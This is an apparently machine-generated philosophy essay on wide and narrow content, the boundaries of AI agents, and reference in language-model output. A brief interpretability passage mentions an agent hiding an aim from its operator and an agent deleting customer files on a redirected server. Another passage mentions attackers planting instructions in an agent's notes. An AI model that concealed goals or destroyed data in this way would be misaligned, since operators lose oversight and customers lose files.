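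Her reading therefore blocks Burge's argument, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain behaviour by narrow *content*. If the computation explains what the visual system does, wide and narrow content are both only interpretations of that computation. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge still holds that perceptual psychologists assumed his view all along without stating it. Egan concludes that the answer depends on what a theory is for. Theories of a mechanism will probably ignore the environment, while theories of how someone behaves in a particular social setting will probably take it into account.

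### Two definitions of narrow content

Everyday explanations sometimes seem to use a content that duplicates share. Egan retells Loar's example of someone who finds a diary without knowing whether its writer lived on Earth or on Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The reader understands why the diarist didn't swim, and would learn nothing more about her reasons by finding out which liquid it was. Burge would need different explanations for a diarist on Earth and one on Twin Earth, and Egan agrees that this would miss a generalisation.

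It is harder to say what the shared content is. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defines narrow content as a function from environments to wide contents. Put Adam's inner state on Earth and it is a belief about water. Put it on Twin Earth and it is a belief about twater. If *s* is an inner state and *e* an environment, and n(s, e) is the wide content that s has in e, then:

**s and t have the same narrow content if and only if n(s, e) = n(t, e) for every environment e.**

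If wide content supervenes on an agent's internal state together with its surroundings and history, then fixing the internal state determines a function from surroundings and history to wide content, and duplicates share that function. An externalist can accept this and still ask what the function explains. Fodor admitted that no sentence can express a narrow content, because any sentence anyone utters already has a wide content. By the time of *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he had decided that psychology could manage without narrow content.

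Chalmers tries to give narrow content truth conditions using *two-dimensional semantics*, which assesses a thought against possible worlds in two ways. The thought's *primary intension* gives its truth value in each world, supposing that world is the actual one. Each of these worlds has a marked individual and time, so that "I", "here" and "now" refer to something. The thought's *secondary intension* gives its truth value in worlds considered as alternatives to the actual one, once the actual world has fixed what the thought refers to.

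If someone learned that the actual world has XYZ in its lakes and taps, they ought to conclude that water is XYZ, so the primary intension of "Water is H2O" is false at such a world. But water is in fact H2O, and on Putnam's view there is no possible world in which it is anything else, so the secondary intension is true everywhere. Adam and his twin share the primary intensions of their thoughts about what they call "water" but differ in the secondary ones. Chalmers identifies narrow content with the primary intension.

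In the folder example, each agent has a state that it would report as "The exports folder holds forty files", and a customer has just added one more file to the live server.

| | The tools reach the copy, which holds 40 files | The tools reach the live server, which holds 41 files |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor: wide content that the function gives | that the folder on the copy holds forty files | that the folder on the live server holds forty files |
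| Chalmers: value of the primary intension | true | false |

Each agent has both rows in full, whichever server it is working on, and its surroundings determine which column applies. But the secondary intensions differ between the runs. For the agent on the copy, the secondary intension is true in any world where the copy's folder holds forty files, however many the live folder holds.

The primary intension roughly matches the internalist's earlier phrase, *the folder that my tools reach holds forty files*. The main advantage of Chalmers's version over Fodor's is that words can express this content. But Chalmers's version depends on the claim that a thinker's inner state settles what the thinker ought to conclude about every way the world might turn out, and critics doubt that anyone's state settles so much. Words that speakers use deferentially also pose a problem. The primary intension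 of "arthritis", as Burge's patient uses it, would be something like *whatever doctors around here call "arthritis"*, but he seems to be worrying about his thigh rather than about doctors' vocabulary.

### Content from experience

In *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002), Terence Horgan and John Tienson look for the shared content in conscious experience. They argue that what an experience is like is enough to give it one kind of content, which philosophers call *phenomenal intentionality*. If a brain in a vat had always had experiences exactly like yours, it would seem to see a red apple on a table whenever you did, even though it had never had any contact with apples or tables. Horgan and Tienson think the two experiences would present the world as being the same way, and so would be accurate under the same conditions. They accept that thoughts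 about water also have a wide content, which they take to arise from experience together with the thinker's connections to the world.

Externalists can object that duplicates need not share their experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists William Lycan, Michael Tye and Jonathan Ellis among those who extend externalism to how things seem to a person. If they are right, the brain in the vat may have different experiences from yours, or none, and the argument starts from an impossible case. It is also not obvious that thinking "Exports are temporary files" has any distinctive feel that could fix its content.

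This theory is also hard to apply to AI agents, because nobody knows whether a language model has experiences. If it has none, the theory gives its states no content. Fodor's and Chalmers's definitions, at least as stated above, can be applied without knowing whether it has experiences.

### Knowledge and persistence

Timothy Williamson challenges the causal argument by using knowledge to explain behaviour, whereas Fodor gave up the psychology of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he describes a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond, at growing risk of being caught. Williamson thinks "he knew there was a diamond in the house" explains the burglar's persistence better than "he believed there was", or even "he truly believed there was". Suppose the burglar believed it only because someone told him a diamond was under the bed, when the only diamond was in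 a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would be true, but he would probably drop it and leave after looking under the bed. Knowledge does not rest on a false premise in this way, so later evidence is less likely to overturn it.

Some invented numbers show how this can matter more over time. Suppose that an agent is searching a server for a file it believes to be there, and that after each step it may meet evidence that makes it give up the belief. A true belief survives each step with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.70, independently of the earlier steps. After five steps the chances of survival are:

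- true belief: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77
- false belief: 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.17

The gap between true and false beliefs is 25 percentage points after one step and about 61 after five. If half of such beliefs are true, an observer who knows only that the agent believes the file is there should expect it to still be searching after five steps 47% of the time. An observer who also knows whether the belief is true should expect 77% if it is true and 17% if it is false. Separating knowledge from lucky true belief would require another figure, for true beliefs that rest on a false premise. If the chance of continuing at each step were 0.85 for these beliefs, a number invented for illustration, 44% of the agents holding them would still be searching after five steps.

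This is all consistent with the second step of the causal argument. Two duplicates, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, start their searches identically. Their searches diverge later because they receive different evidence from their surroundings, and from then on they are no longer duplicates. Williamson argues that people mostly want to explain long stretches of behaviour, in which an agent and its surroundings keep affecting each other.

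An internalist can reply that a description of the agent's internal state, together with a separate description of its environment, predicts just as well. Let N be the internal state, E the environment including its history, and W the wide state, such as knowing that the file is there. If N and E together determine W, as most externalists would accept, then for any later action A:

**P(A | N, E, W) = P(A | N, E).**

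Someone who has both descriptions learns nothing more from being told what the agent knows. They will often predict the agent's behaviour better than someone who is told only what it knows, because a full description also includes which folder the file is in and the order in which the agent will look.

Williamson answers a simpler version of this reply, which treats knowing as an internal condition combined with a separate external one. Suppose an agent has two tools for listing a folder's contents. In the first case it relies on tool A, which works, while tool B is broken. In the second it relies on tool B, which works, while tool A is broken. In both cases it knows that the folder is empty. Now combine the agent's internal state from the first case with the environment from the second. The agent is relying on tool A, which is broken, so it doesn't know that the folder is empty, even if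 it is. Yet the internal state and the environment were each compatible with knowing, so knowing depends on how the two fit together and can't be reduced to a pair of separate conditions.

This doesn't refute the equation, which uses all of N and all of E and allows them to interact. But applying the equation may require a great deal of information. An operator who knows only that an agent knows where a file is can make a fair guess that the agent will find it, without a list of the server's contents or a record of the agent's activations. The internalist's pair of descriptions is always at least as accurate as an explanation that cites knowledge, but the explanation that cites knowledge is often simpler, and it groups together cases that have little else in common.

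### Reading the contents of an AI system

The choice between wide and narrow content matters in practice when researchers try to read an AI system's beliefs and goals from its workings. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a long-term project of *thought logging*, in which one system would list another's main attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program includes the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough for safety, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

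He grants that someone could in principle predict everything a system does from its algorithm and its interaction with the environment, without mentioning content. He defends using content because people could hardly follow such a prediction, and because it would give no reasons for what the system did and might miss generalisations. This also answers those who would apply the causal argument to narrow content too, and drop it along with wide content.

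Externalism is a difficulty for thought logging, because nobody could read wide contents off a system's computational state alone. Chalmers suggests three ways to live with it:

- **Include the environment.** The interpreter receives facts about the system's surroundings as well as its workings. It isn't obvious in advance how to specify these facts, and some of them may be unknown.
- **Log only narrow content.** Chalmers believes that all mental states have narrow as well as wide content, and that the narrow kind may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
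- **Mix the two.** The interpreter uses environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks this usually loses little explanatory power.

In the folder example, a narrow log of either run would contain the agent's goal that *the folder my tools reach* be empty, its judgement that the folder holds forty files, and its decision to delete them. Reviewers could predict the command from this log. They could also see whether the agent thought the files were disposable, or had some aim that it kept out of its replies to the operator. Unlike findings from a wide log, whatever they find in a narrow log of one copy of a system holds for every duplicate, wherever it runs.

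A reviewer could not tell from the log alone that customers are about to lose forty files, or that the agent is wrong if it takes those files to be spare copies. The reviewer would also have to know which server the tools reach. Using wide content would not remove this need, because interpreters would have to know the same fact to determine the wide content. For most safety questions, then, narrow content seems to be enough, but only if reviewers combine it with a separate account of the environment.

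Predicting the agent's behaviour also depends on choosing the right narrow description of its goal. Suppose engineers redirect the agent's tools to another server halfway through the job and tell it so. If its goal concerns *whichever folder my tools reach*, it will start deleting files on the new server. If its goal concerns *the folder my operator meant when the job began*, it will stop or ask to be reconnected. Both descriptions fit everything the agent did before the switch, but they correspond to different dispositions, so the difference is internal to the agent. Someone relying on a log that recorded the wrong description would mispredict what the agent does next.

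## What counts as the inside of an AI agent?

To find out whether content supervenes on an agent's inside, we need to compare two agents that are alike inside, so we need to know what the inside includes. For human beings, philosophers usually draw the line at the skin or the skull, but an AI agent has neither. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that internal duplicates may be much more elusive for AI. They ask, without answering, whether two copies of a neural network are duplicates if they run on computers of different power, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is internal or external to it.

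### Copies and databases

Requiring duplicates to match physically would be too strict, because two physically different computers can compute the same function from the same weights. Requiring every number to match is also rather strict. Processors round off long sums, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies between types of chip. The same model can therefore compute slightly different activations from the same text on two machines, and occasionally output a different word.

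Speed can also affect whether two machines count as internal duplicates. Suppose a scaffold cuts the model off after sixty seconds, when a fast machine has finished its answer and a slow one is halfway through. Under the dispositional internalism described earlier, the two machines are duplicates if only the order of their inner states counts, but not if timing counts as well. However, it is hard to see why the slower machine would be thinking about a different folder, so whether timing counts makes little difference to the dispute about content.

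Whether the database counts as inside the agent matters more. In the earlier example, two companies used "exports" differently, and neither agent's text mentioned the difference. Suppose each company has a glossary that defines the word, and its agent can query the glossary but has not yet done so. If the glossaries are outside the agents, the agents are still duplicates, and any difference in what they believe about exports counts against internalism. If the glossaries are inside, the agents were never duplicates, so such a difference is compatible with internalism.

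### What a user talks to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers approaches the question of the agent's boundary by asking what we are talking to when we talk to a chatbot. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, meaning only that people can interpret its behaviour as if it believed things. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that he is looking for a single, unified system that actually processes the inputs, produces the outputs and lasts through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match those that theorists attribute to it. He considers four candidates.

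The *model* is an abstract function, defined by an architecture and a set of weights. Chalmers rejects it because an abstract function need not run anywhere and does not change during a conversation. Even when it runs, its behavior varies so much between conversations that no coherent description fits it.

A *hardware instance* is a particular piece of hardware running the model for a time. But a provider may send successive messages in a conversation to hardware in New York, Texas and California, and one processor may serve many conversations at once. If users were talking to hardware instances, a user could talk to several individuals in one conversation, and each might be handling other users' conversations at the same time.

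A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real enough for customers to rely on, even though no single machine holds it.

However, companies sometimes switch models during a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model. A new virtual instance then replaces the old one, but the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he calls one instance the successor of another if the system routes the earlier instance's conversational history to the later one as context. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. More exactly, the series consists of the periods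 in which each instance handles one step.

This argument gives persistence more weight than unity, and not everyone accepts that anything persists. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion, because a transcript and some similarity of weights are too weak a connection between one step and the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer. A model stores vectors called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. They conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread, even when a conversation changes models.

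The links show that the steps of a conversation depend closely on one another, but they add nothing to the base. The model computes its keys and values from its weights and the text, so the same model on another machine can rebuild them from the transcript, though a different model has to compute its own.

Congdon objects that a system could in principle alternate between two companies' models from token to token. He expects the reply would still be coherent, although he has not tried it, and he infers that threads exist only at the level of single tokens, if at all. This seems a better argument against virtual instances than against threads, since Chalmers's definition lets a thread pass through any number of models. Congdon also mentions mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different sub-networks. But as Beckmann and Butlin point out, all tokens in such a model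 share the same attention layers, so the tokens remain linked.

### Characters in the conversation

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) say that users talk to a *character*, a person-like thing with stable dispositions that a language model simulates. They argue that characters exist in conversations, not inside models. In their view, the user predicts the character by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the model keeps a similar picture of the user, and the character emerges from this mutual modelling.

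The argument relies on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states when attributing them is the most efficient way to predict it accurately. It begins with two people who play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons. Someone could predict the queen's next remark from her desire to keep order at court. But her player's desires and beliefs would predict it just as well, and would also explain what happens when the players interrupt the game to argue about the rules. Attributing minds to the two players is therefore enough for prediction, so the queen and the bard have no minds of their own.

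Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot's character has any such player behind it. They argue that several models may contribute to a single character, and they cite early evidence that a trained model's behaviour makes no psychological sense outside conversations between a user and an assistant. They also deny that the character is a projection like Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to make the same predictions about Wilson, but two users can check their predictions about a chatbot's character against what it does next.

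All this depends on Dennett's view, which Keeling and Street do not try to defend. If they are right, the context and the model's dispositions to generate text from it fully constitute a character's psychological profile. Another model could therefore take over the character if its dispositions were similar enough. A character that training has built into the weights, but that no conversation has yet brought out, would be only a potential mind.

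The user's part is less clear. If the context and the model's dispositions settle the character's profile, the user contributes only words, and the character supervenes on the weights and the context. Locating the character in the conversation rather than in the model then doesn't change the proposed supervenience base. But if the user's understanding also helps constitute the character, two conversations with identical text could contain different characters because one of the users is joking.

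Each of these candidates counts a different set of facts as internal. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the two folder runs, which differ only in which server the tools reach.

| Candidate | Facts that become internal | The two folder runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | architecture and weights | one individual takes part in both |
| Hardware instance | the weights and the whole state of the machine, including other people's conversations | duplicates only if the machines' states match |
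| Virtual instance | the weights, the conversation so far and the activations | duplicates |
| Thread | the same, and which model handled each earlier step | duplicates |
| Character | the conversation so far and the current model's dispositions to continue it | duplicates |

On the thread view, part of an agent's past is internal to it. Suppose two conversations now have the same text and the same model, but a different model wrote one of the earlier replies in the second conversation. The present virtual instances are duplicates, but they belong to threads with different histories. An internalist who accepts the thread view could therefore let content depend on which model wrote that reply.

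Chalmers's definition fits chatbots better than agents that work for days. When an agent's context fills up, the scaffold may replace the transcript with a short summary and a file of notes. Strictly speaking, the thread ends there because the system has not passed on the history itself, but the agent continues the job, largely by relying on the file.

### Otto's notebook

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some of a person's beliefs can be outside the body. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he carries everywhere, and goes there too. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the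 notebook does for him what memory does for her. Under their *parity principle*, a part of the world that does a job we would count as cognitive if it were done in the head is part of the cognitive process.

They do not extend this to every note or reference book. Otto's case has four features that make the notebook resemble memory, and an agent's notes file may or may not share them:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant. A scaffold that puts the whole file into every prompt guarantees this. One that lets the model decide when to search the file does not, and a warning that customers still need a folder could go unread until the folder was empty.
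2. The information is available to him without difficulty. The same is true of a short file that the scaffold loads. With a large one the agent depends on a search tool, and a search for "exports" may miss a note about customer downloads.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads. Engineers have good reason to discourage this in an agent, since an attacker who can write to the file can plant false notes or instructions. The more carefully an agent checks its notes, the less they work like beliefs.
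4. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook for that reason. Setting consciousness aside, a note that the agent wrote after inspecting the folder qualifies, whereas a note from an operator or another agent does not.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, that the agent consciously endorsed the information in the past, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. Even without it, a large database that an agent occasionally searches meets the other three conditions poorly. A short file of the agent's own notes, loaded on every call, meets them about as well as Otto's notebook does.

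Parity is unusually easy to argue for with the loaded file, because the transcript also reaches the model from outside on every call and the model processes both texts in the same way. Anyone who counts the transcript as internal therefore needs a reason to exclude the file.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a thing does not make it part of you. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, and its bending affects that temperature, but the room does not bend. Similarly, Otto's constant use of the notebook shows that his thinking depends on it, not that any of his mind is in it. They add that cognitive states have content that does not derive from anyone's conventions. The ink in the notebook has only the meaning that English speakers have given it.

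Clark replies that he never meant that coupling makes a notebook think, just as a single neuron doesn't think. In his view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind because of the job it does in the whole system, and it couldn't do that job without being coupled to him. He also points out that picturing a Venn diagram to solve a problem surely counts as thinking, even though the diagram's meaning is conventional.

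This is a good answer to the thermostat, but the question then becomes whether the job really is the same. Adams and Aizawa think that human memory works quite differently from looking things up in a notebook. For an agent, their objection is much weaker once a note is in the context, because the model then processes the note exactly as it processes the transcript. The objection remains as strong for a note in a database that the agent has never read. Their condition about conventions is harder to apply because the transcript is also in English. If the condition excludes the notes file, it probably excludes the transcript too.

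### Vehicles outside, content from outside

The extended mind thesis is about where the vehicles of content are, while externalism about content is about what gives them their content, and neither implies the other. The belief of Burge's patient may be entirely in his head even if its content depends on how other people use "arthritis", just as a mosquito bite is entirely on the skin even though only a mosquito can cause one. Conversely, Chalmers thinks that beliefs can extend into notebooks and that all mental states have narrow content.

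Clark and Chalmers draw the contrast using a twin of Otto who matches him from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" in his notebook. They say that this twin believes the museum is on 51st Street. He will walk to 51st Street, whereas Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth act alike. The notebook helps produce behaviour now, while the relevant facts in Putnam's and Burge's cases may be distant or long past.

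Suppose two agents have the same weights and the same context, but the first agent's notes file says "Exports are temporary files" and the second's says that some exports are permanent records. If the files are parts of the agents, the agents may well have different beliefs, but they also differ internally, so the case doesn't refute internalism. Now suppose both agents have the first file but work in the two companies that use "exports" differently. All their vehicles match, whether or not the files count as parts of the agents, so a difference in content would be a counterexample to internalism.

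### Traces in the environment

Otto deliberately writes things down, but the simple learning agents in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) can use their surroundings as memory without any instruction or separate incentive to do so. The paper defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made some different observation earlier. In its example, a reader, Alice, folds down the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she has already seen it unfolded.

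Their theorem concerns a history H, a sequence of past observations and actions that contains at least one artifact and more than one observation. It states that there is a shorter sequence H′, with one observation fewer, such that

**I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′).**

Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof removes the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. Anyone who has the artifact can work out that observation, so including it would add no information. The shorter sequence is therefore just as useful for predicting the next observation. With k artifacts, an agent can drop k observations.

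This works only if the artifact determines both what the earlier observation was and when it happened, because H′ leaves out the observation at a particular moment. Alice could not usually learn that much from a folded corner. Real traces tend to be vaguer, and Martin and colleagues leave open what can be proved about traces that give only partial information.

The experiments use a grid of 13 × 13 cells in which an agent has to find a hidden goal. The agent sees the nine cells around it as an image of 24 × 24 pixels, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. Martin and colleagues compare agents that can see a path on the ground with agents that can't. They conclude that an agent has externalised memory if it earns at least as much reward as an agent of the same design that has more capacity but no path. Capacity means the number of weights an agent can adjust as it learns. The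 table gives the average total reward over thirty runs for agents that use a simple linear learning rule.

| What the agent can see | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
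| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action earned over three times as much reward as agents with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues put the externalised memory here at no more than 48 weights per action. But the same small agents did about as well as agents with 400 weights and no path, so the figure depends on which agents one compares. Small neural networks of every size tested also earned more on average when they could see the shortest path, though sometimes only slightly more.

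A random path also helped, which suggests that the agents were not merely following the path to the goal. But the landmarks helped too, and they contain no record of what the agent has done. The fixed paths were also there before the agent took its first step, so they are more like signposts than memories.

The fading trail is a better test because the agent's own movements draw it, making it the only trace in these experiments that records the agent's past. With the trail, agents with 256 weights earned 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 that agents with 400 weights earned without one. But the evidence is weakest in this experiment, because the result is partly due to a dip in the baseline. Without a trail, agents with 400 weights did worse than those with 256, and those with 576 earned 7,784.

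Martin and colleagues also apply three criteria that other researchers have used to argue that slime mould trails are external memories. A memory should improve decisions and be able to change, and some process should select what is relevant. The fixed paths fail the second criterion, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the criteria may need refining. An agent's notes file could meet all three more easily than Otto's conditions, since none of the three criteria requires the agent to believe what it reads.

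Later experiments will have to test whether agents can learn to leave useful traces on purpose. The results also do not settle whether a trail is ever part of an agent. Martin and colleagues could state them only by counting the weights as the agent's capacity and the trail as part of its environment. If they had counted both as part of the agent, they would have found only that an agent with more memory does better.

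### Is the boundary a matter of choice?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices of this kind. They start from a common account on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. To decide whether a system meets these conditions, an observer has to make four commitments, which together form a *reference frame*:

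1. **A boundary.** When a person uses a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. One can likewise draw the line around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy for the agent may depend on which.
2. **A set of causal variables.** These help to determine whether the system originates its own actions. An analysis may find an agent when it describes a situation with one set of variables and no agent when it uses another.
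3. **A principle for recognising goals.** Without one, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.
4. **A standard for adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues offer philosophical arguments but no formal proof. They call the choice of boundary arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their examples show that there are often several reasonable boundaries, but some may still be better than others. They mention one way to choose, suggested by Dennett's work, which is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that there may be no single clearly correct answer, because people who ask which individual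 they are dealing with may care about prediction, welfare or responsibility.

Even if people could draw the boundary of an agent wherever they liked, they could not choose whether what is inside it fixes the content of the agent's states. Similarly, a train passenger can choose to measure her speed relative to the train or to the track, but she can't choose what the measured speed will be. If the boundary encloses the weights, activations and context, two agents that match in all three either can or cannot differ in content. Including the notes file as well raises a different question, which may have a different answer.

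Some of the dispute is therefore verbal. One philosopher may say that the two company glossaries show that content is wide, and another may deny it, even though they agree on all the facts and differ only over whether a glossary is part of an agent. An internalist can settle cases like this by redrawing the agent's boundary to include the notes, the glossary and, less plausibly, even the server that the tools reach.

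The arthritis and "Feynman" cases are much harder to handle by widening the agent's boundary. The internalist would have to count other people's use of the word "arthritis" as part of the patient, and the naming of a baby many years ago as part of someone who has barely heard of Feynman. For a language model, the internalist might have to count the people who wrote its training data as part of it. Internalism would then survive only because almost nothing was left outside the agent.

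## Where do a language model's words get their reference?

When a language model outputs "Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician", readers take the name to refer to Peano, though the model has had contact only with text, never with Peano himself. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* retells their story of a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might learn to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but Bender and Koller think it wouldn't know what the word means, because it couldn't connect the word to coconuts.

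Several philosophers argue that a language model's words refer to things by way of the people who wrote the text it was trained on. Their claim is about the words a model outputs. The name "Peano" in that output could refer to the mathematician even if nothing inside the model represented him.

### Borrowing a name

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make this reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They describe Luke, who reads an article consisting of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and repeats it. The proof was in fact Kurt Gödel's. Luke's only belief about Peano is false, and he couldn't pick Peano out from other mathematicians. Still, he has said something false about Peano, so he has referred to him. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

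1. A speaker can refer to someone without having met him, knowing anything true about him or being able to recognise him.
2. A word gets its reference from its *natural history*, the causal links between a community's use of the word and the thing itself.
3. A model's inputs are not bare strings of symbols, because people have used these strings to refer to things.
4. So a model that continues this use may refer to the same things.

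Two premises of the octopus argument are that a model receives only the forms of words and that form alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the second premise, but they think a word's form and history together determine its reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen build on Kripke's account of names, which also requires someone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he breaks the chain linking the name to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't state it, and that it would amount to a general intention to take part in a language community. They know of no clear argument either way on whether a model can have this intention.

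### Water and oxygen

Ostertag disputes the second step in his 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*. He argues that *naive externalism*, his name for the view that natural history alone gives a word its reference, explains too little.

He uses a theory of explanation on which explaining something means saying why it happened rather than something else. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis when José and Maryan, who never had syphilis, do not, but it wouldn't explain why he has paresis when another untreated patient doesn't.

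Natural history can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth have dealt with H2O and not XYZ. It is less able to explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Whenever people dealt with water, they also dealt with oxygen, so the word's history leads back to both.

Ostertag considers whether "water" could refer to pure H2O because ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use the word only for that. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which isn't pure H2O. If speakers defer only to chemists' scientific usage, the naive externalist has to explain how they single out that usage without any relevant beliefs or intentions. Scientific usage also varies. Ostertag quotes Michael Weisberg's observation that a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may mean something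 narrower by "water".

The oxygen example is perhaps weaker than Ostertag thinks. People don't call the air around them "water", even though it contains oxygen, and this is also part of the word's history. But the isotope example suggests that the word's history will leave some choices open.

If Ostertag is right that history alone doesn't give "water" its reference, his objection concerns how the word came to refer to H2O in the first place, which is as much a puzzle for human speakers as for models. However it did, the word already referred to H2O when Luke or a model picked it up, and a borrower doesn't have to fix its reference again. Ostertag also grants that history explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, and an externalist needs only that to show that duplicates' words can differ in reference.

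Ostertag's reply does show that a word's history alone doesn't establish its reference. If speakers' intentions helped to fix what a word refers to, people who borrow the word may need intentions too, as Kripke thought. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if borrowing a word doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

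### Training as a link in the chain

Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that people do, and argues that many of their words still refer to the same things as ours. His claim is about what the words refer to, not what a model means to refer to by using them. In his view, a model borrows reference from its training data without needing such mental states, because training preserves reference. He applies this first to proper names, then to a much wider class of words he calls paradigm terms.

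He contrasts such a model with a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher". He doesn't count that output as a sentence of English. A plausible reason for treating the model differently is that it outputs "Kripke" because people used that name for Kripke. If they had called him something else, the model would have learned that name instead, while the generator would have produced the same letters.

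*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that inherited reference doesn't yet explain which kind of internal organisation lets that reference guide a model's behaviour. This is true, but a word can refer without giving its user much guidance. Luke, for example, refers to Peano even though he can do almost nothing with the name except repeat it.

### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right intentions, and that language models can't have them.

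Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says this because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. They expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have a more sensible interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain and is about footwear in Canada.

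These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in being led to speak by a thought containing the first concept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think deference can't replace intentions, for two reasons. First, English speakers have used "bat" for both the animal and the club for centuries, so a general intention to talk as they do doesn't determine which one a speaker means. Second, deferring to someone already requires the right kind of inner state. Lucy, their version of Luke, acquires a concept of Peano from a web page, and this concept explains her later uses of the name. If she then named her aardvark Peano, explaining her uses of the name for the aardvark would require a second concept.

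They allow one exception. If Sita overhears that "a bat" is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which kind of bat, her word means whatever the first speaker meant. They consider such cases rare among people, but the exception shows that a speaker can pass on a meaning without choosing it. Defenders of inherited reference think models do roughly this all the time. The difficulty for a model is that it usually has no single earlier speaker to follow.

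Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying models even implicit intentions:

- Models process tokens, and engineers choose these for efficiency, so they often don't match units of meaning.
- A model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the model marks its data as language.
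- Training adjusts the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens go together.

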